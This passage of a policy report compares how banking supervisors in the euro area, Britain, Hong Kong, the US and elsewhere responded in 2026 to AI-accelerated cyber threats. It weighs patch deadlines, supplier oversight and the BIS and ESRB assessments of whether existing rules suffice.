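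Under these rules, a firm must scan the systems behind its critical functions at least once a week. It must track the outside software libraries those systems use, check how its suppliers handle flaws, and confirm that each repair has worked. It also needs an emergency procedure for urgent patches. The firm must set deadlines for installing patches and decide what happens when it can't meet them, but the law doesn't specify how long the deadlines should be.

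The weekly scanning minimum predates Mythos Preview. If a flaw becomes public at a random time between two scans, a bank that relied on scanning alone would find it three and a half days later on average. DORA also requires firms to follow reliable sources of news about flaws, so a bank should often hear sooner. But a bank could scan as often as the law requires and still find a flaw days after attackers had an exploit.

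On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the large euro area banks under direct ECB supervision. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) called DORA's requirements "highly relevant and valid" and asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. The plan had to name concrete measures, the people responsible, the resources and the dates.

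Buch wanted banks to patch software faster "at scale", improve their monitoring and check whether their oversight of suppliers was still adequate. They should begin with systems that face the internet, then move on to cloud and in-house systems. They should have enough staff to patch more often, and procedures that allow emergency repairs without making systems unstable. Where a supplier runs the system, the contract should reflect these requirements too.

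The most demanding request may be an older one. Buch told banks to deal "without delay" with weaknesses that the ECB had already found in inspections and in its 2024 cyber resilience stress test. This is harder to answer with a general promise than a call for speed is, because the supervisor has a list of each bank's unfixed problems.

The ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. This gives banks more time to fix their IT, because the people who answer supervisors' questions about it are often the same people who do the repairs.

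In *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, the law firm A&O Shearman called the letter a "material escalation" of supervisory expectations. The plan and its due date fit that description, but the letter sets no time limit for fixing flaws, and Buch wrote that AI amplifies existing risks rather than introducing entirely new ones.

One EU deadline is measured in hours, but it applies to makers of software and other digital products. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has given them 24 hours to report a flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) explains. The deadline covers only the warning, because the maker often has no patch by then. The reports go to a single EU platform, which will hold a list of unfixed flaws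 that would be valuable to attackers.

### Britain's statement and its industry guidance

The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued their joint statement on 15 May. It covers governance, the handling of flaws, suppliers, protection, and response and recovery. A footnote says the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations". Under the statement, boards should understand the risk well enough to set a direction, and spending should take account of systems that their makers no longer support. Firms should also consider whether they have suitable insurance.

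On patching, the authorities want firms to assess and repair flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", while limiting the operational risks of doing so. British regulators fined the RBS group a total of £56 million after its failed upgrade in 2012, and the statement doesn't say how many outages they would now accept in exchange for faster repairs. That leaves the hardest choice to each bank, and a cautious manager could still delay patches until the next maintenance window.

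CMORG, whose members include banks, insurers, market infrastructure operators and public authorities, published more specific guidance in June. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports the group's view that repair times "may need to compress from weeks to days, and in some cases hours".

CMORG advises each firm to set repair targets according to risk, and to report its exposure and the results of its repairs, according to Financial Institutions News. It doesn't set a single time limit in hours for all firms. It also wants security staff to work with the people who write and run software, and firms to prepare for large, coordinated rounds of patching across connected systems. Coordination matters because a bank that changes its payment software on its own may no longer be able to exchange messages with others.

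For the bank in the web server example, a target in hours would rule out most of its 21-day process. The bank could not spend five days on tests, two on approval and six waiting for a window. It would have to try the patch on a few machines, watch them briefly and install it everywhere else the same day.

The guidance is voluntary, but banks may find it hard to ignore. The joint statement tells firms to keep up with CMORG's publications, and a supervisor could easily ask a bank why it had chosen a slower target. The law firm Freshfields concludes from the two documents together that firms must take active steps to make their governance fast enough. The FCA's review and a companion article by the Bank of England followed on 2 September. Another law firm, TLT, called them a "step-change in regulatory focus" in *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, although the FCA had said that its review introduced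 no new rules. Law firms sell advice on new requirements, so they have some reason to present a reminder of existing rules as a new requirement.

### Hong Kong

On 2 June 2026, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, sent them a circular titled *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats*. The HKMA told banks to check whether their defences, including their patching procedures, would still work if AI made attacks faster and more numerous, and to check their suppliers' defences in the same way.

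The circular emphasizes recovery more than the British statement does. The HKMA expects successful breaches to become more likely, so it says banks should review their plans for major attacks and test them where appropriate. It had earlier recommended that banks keep an extra, secure backup of their data. It now says banks that have one should consider improving it, and those that decided against one should reconsider.

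In a separate letter on operational resilience, HKMA (2026) asked banks for a "clear risk-based framework" for deciding when and in what order to make repairs. Banks set the timing themselves, as they do under DORA.

The HKMA also set up a task force where authorities, financial firms and cyber experts share what they learn about AI threats. It is developing a test of how banks respond to and recover from an actual breach, and planned a trial with selected institutions for late 2026. A Hong Kong statute protects the computer systems of critical infrastructure, and a code of practice that took effect on the day of the circular sets out how banks covered by the statute can comply. The securities regulator sent a similar circular to brokers and crypto trading platforms that day, according to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*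 (2026).

### Other countries

In May Mark Branson, president of the German regulator BaFin, reported a new division for "IT spotlight" inspections, which take far less time than full reviews. Full reviews are too slow for checking on a threat that changes every few months. Branson also called for faster patching, according to *When machines attack*.

Australia's two main regulators have written to firms. The securities regulator, ASIC, called on them to patch faster and test whether important controls still work. The prudential regulator, APRA, warned that AI would make attacks more likely, faster and larger. The two held joint discussions with industry and published a checklist for boards and executives in August.

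Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, called in April for faster patching, and the regulator and central bank then formally requested short-term measures. Canada's OSFI expects boards to get timely information on how faster threats could affect prevention, detection and recovery. Singapore's central bank formed a taskforce with the banking association to share information and write guidance. New York's Department of Financial Services listed steps that firms should consider when threats are unusually high, including some to improve detection and recovery.

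US federal authorities have asked less of banks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that AI had greatly sped up the discovery of flaws, but stressed that banks should have flexibility in how they adopt AI. A presidential order in June directed the Treasury to create a clearinghouse within 30 days. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and set priorities for repairs and patch distribution. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, including banks, take part voluntarily.

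### Why there is no deadline in hours

The authorities don't explain why they let banks set their own repair times, but there is a good reason not to set one short deadline for every flaw. In the earlier illustration, an outage cost £10 million and a breach £50 million. Testing a fix for three days left a 0.2% chance of an outage, and testing it for one day left a 0.6% chance. Attackers used 14 of the year's 1,000 flaws, and each of those 14 carried a 5% chance of a breach over three days, or about 1.7% over one.

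Suppose a regulator orders the bank to install every patch within one day instead of three. The shorter testing time adds £40,000 in expected outages for each of the 986 flaws that nobody attacks, or about £39 million in all. The bank saves about £1.6 million on each of the 14 flaws that are attacked, or £23 million in all. The rule would therefore leave the bank about £17 million worse off, while applying the deadline only to those 14 flaws would leave it £23 million better off.

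A bank can't always tell in advance which flaws those are. A deadline could start when someone confirms an attack, which is roughly how CISA's catalogue works for US federal agencies, though they have usually had about three weeks to fix the flaw. With these figures, the one-day rule for everything would be worthwhile if attackers used more than 24 of the 1,000 flaws. A blanket deadline could therefore become sensible if AI makes many more flaws worth exploiting.

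### What the authorities agree on

*When machines attack* reports that authorities are converging on similar demands. They hold the board and senior managers responsible for cyber risk instead of leaving it to technical staff. They want faster patching, quicker recovery, closer oversight of suppliers and more information sharing. They scale these demands to a firm's size, complexity and risk.

The authorities agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen separate judgements would be, because they read each other's work. The annex to Buch's letter refers banks to the British joint statement, the CMORG guidance and advice from the Canadian and Singaporean cyber agencies. Any omission in the first few documents could easily have carried over into the later ones.

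Supervisors can also use similar wording while putting very different amounts of pressure on banks. Euro area banks had to give their supervisor a plan with dates, while US banks got a speech and an invitation to cooperate. The BIS paper treats both as part of the same shift.

Scaling demands to a bank's size makes sense for costs, since a small lender can't run a global bank's security operation. It makes less sense for shared flaws, because an attacker with an AI model can try the same exploit on small and large banks. The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) notes that the weakest link may affect the stability of the whole system. The BIS paper partly meets this objection by saying that every institution needs a sound minimum, but it doesn't specify how quickly institutions must fix flaws to meet it.

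Suppliers are harder still to oversee, because a bank supervisor usually has no direct power over a software company. An exception is DORA, which lets the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities oversee technology companies that are critical to finance. The authorities have been asking large providers how they manage AI-related threats and how they would keep services running, according to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*.

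### Are the existing rules enough?

The BIS paper concludes that authorities "do not have to start from a blank page", because international standards already provide a solid foundation. The ESRB sounds much less confident in its July report, which describes a lasting rise in systemic cyber risk for which "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists". The board had raised its rating of that risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

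Much of the difference comes from what each body is judging. The BIS paper mainly discusses rules for individual firms, while the ESRB's formal warning applies the phrase to a case in which many institutions or critical services are hit at once. The warning also calls DORA a "comprehensive framework" for firms to manage their IT risks, and doesn't ask anyone to replace it. "Fully effective" is also a standard that few safeguards in finance would meet.

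The BIS paper and the ESRB differ on patching inside a bank. The BIS paper advises banks to carry out established practices faster. The ESRB doubts that current practices can cope with large numbers of serious flaws. It expects banks to have to choose between patching quickly and having less stable systems, testing properly and staying exposed in the meantime, and putting off minor flaws that attackers might combine. A bank could also switch to a new approach, but that might fail to fix serious flaws in time.

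Suppose a bank has one test system, and each critical patch occupies it for five days, so the bank can test six patches a month. If the number it needs to test rises from four to twelve, telling staff to hurry won't help much. The bank could change its practice instead. Buying a second test system would keep risk at its old level. The bank could also take more risk, either by testing several patches together, which makes a fault harder to trace, or by testing each one for half as long and accepting more outages.

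The existing rules allow any of these choices. DORA already requires emergency procedures and lets banks shorten their own deadlines. If supervisors tolerate some of the planned outages that faster patching will cause, the BIS paper is probably right that they don't need a new rulebook for individual banks.

The ESRB has the better argument on shared flaws, because a bank can obey every rule and still depend on an open-source library that nobody has time to repair. DORA makes most firms keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that the register may miss companies and components further down the chain. The EU also has a framework for coordinating its financial authorities in a major cyber incident. But the people who would write the patch are outside those authorities, so the ESRB wants AI companies, software makers and open-source maintainers involved as well.

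The American clearinghouse comes closest to that idea because it would combine the search for flaws with the distribution of patches. It relies on voluntary participation by companies, and it can't install anything at a bank. The BIS paper also accepts that some gaps remain, so its position is closer to the ESRB's than their most quotable sentences suggest.

### New Zealand and the end of 2026

On 17 November the Reserve Bank of New Zealand published a financial stability report that drew on the BIS paper. The central bank and the country's markets regulator had recently set out what they expect of firms on cyber controls, governance and preparation for incidents, according to News Wire. The Reserve Bank was also reviewing whether payment and settlement systems could withstand and recover from a cyber event. Recent incidents at those systems had not raised concerns.

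A binding standard will follow in 2028. It will require banks and other deposit takers to identify their critical operations, decide how much disruption is acceptable and get better at restoring service, News Wire reported. The standard covers disruption in general, not just disruption caused by AI. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow seven- or eightfold between the report and the start of 2028.

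The report also described a stress test that the Reserve Bank ran with Australia's APRA. In the test, New Zealand's four largest banks survived a severe downturn and could keep lending. The scenario combined a cyber event with an oil price shock, a 6% fall in GDP and sharp falls in property prices. The result is reassuring about the banks' capital, but it doesn't show how quickly they can patch a server, since a bank that took 69 days to fix an exploited flaw could still have passed.

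After the October deadline, euro area supervisors were to discuss each plan with the bank and follow its progress. Buch also promised to compare the plans and share the conclusions with the banks, so the public may see little of them.

### Have banks become faster?

No supervisor is known to have published banks' repair times before and after April 2026. Moody's median of 69 days mostly reflects earlier behaviour. The best sign of change is The Star's report that large US banks were sometimes patching flaws within days when they might once have left them for weeks. That report relies on unnamed sources and gives no average. The action plans sent to the ECB contain target dates for improvements, which banks can miss.

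Banks should have data on how long they take to fix flaws, because DORA requires firms to record every flaw they detect in their systems and monitor it until they resolve it. A supervisor could collect the start and end dates and publish the median time without naming any bank.

A supervisor comparing banks would have to choose the measure carefully, because banks set their own deadlines. If the measure were missed deadlines, a bank that allows itself 30 days and meets that deadline for 95% of its patches would look better than one that allows seven days and meets it for 70%, even if the first bank installed hardly any patches in the first week. A fairer measure would be the share of exploited flaws on internet-facing systems that each bank had not fixed after seven days.
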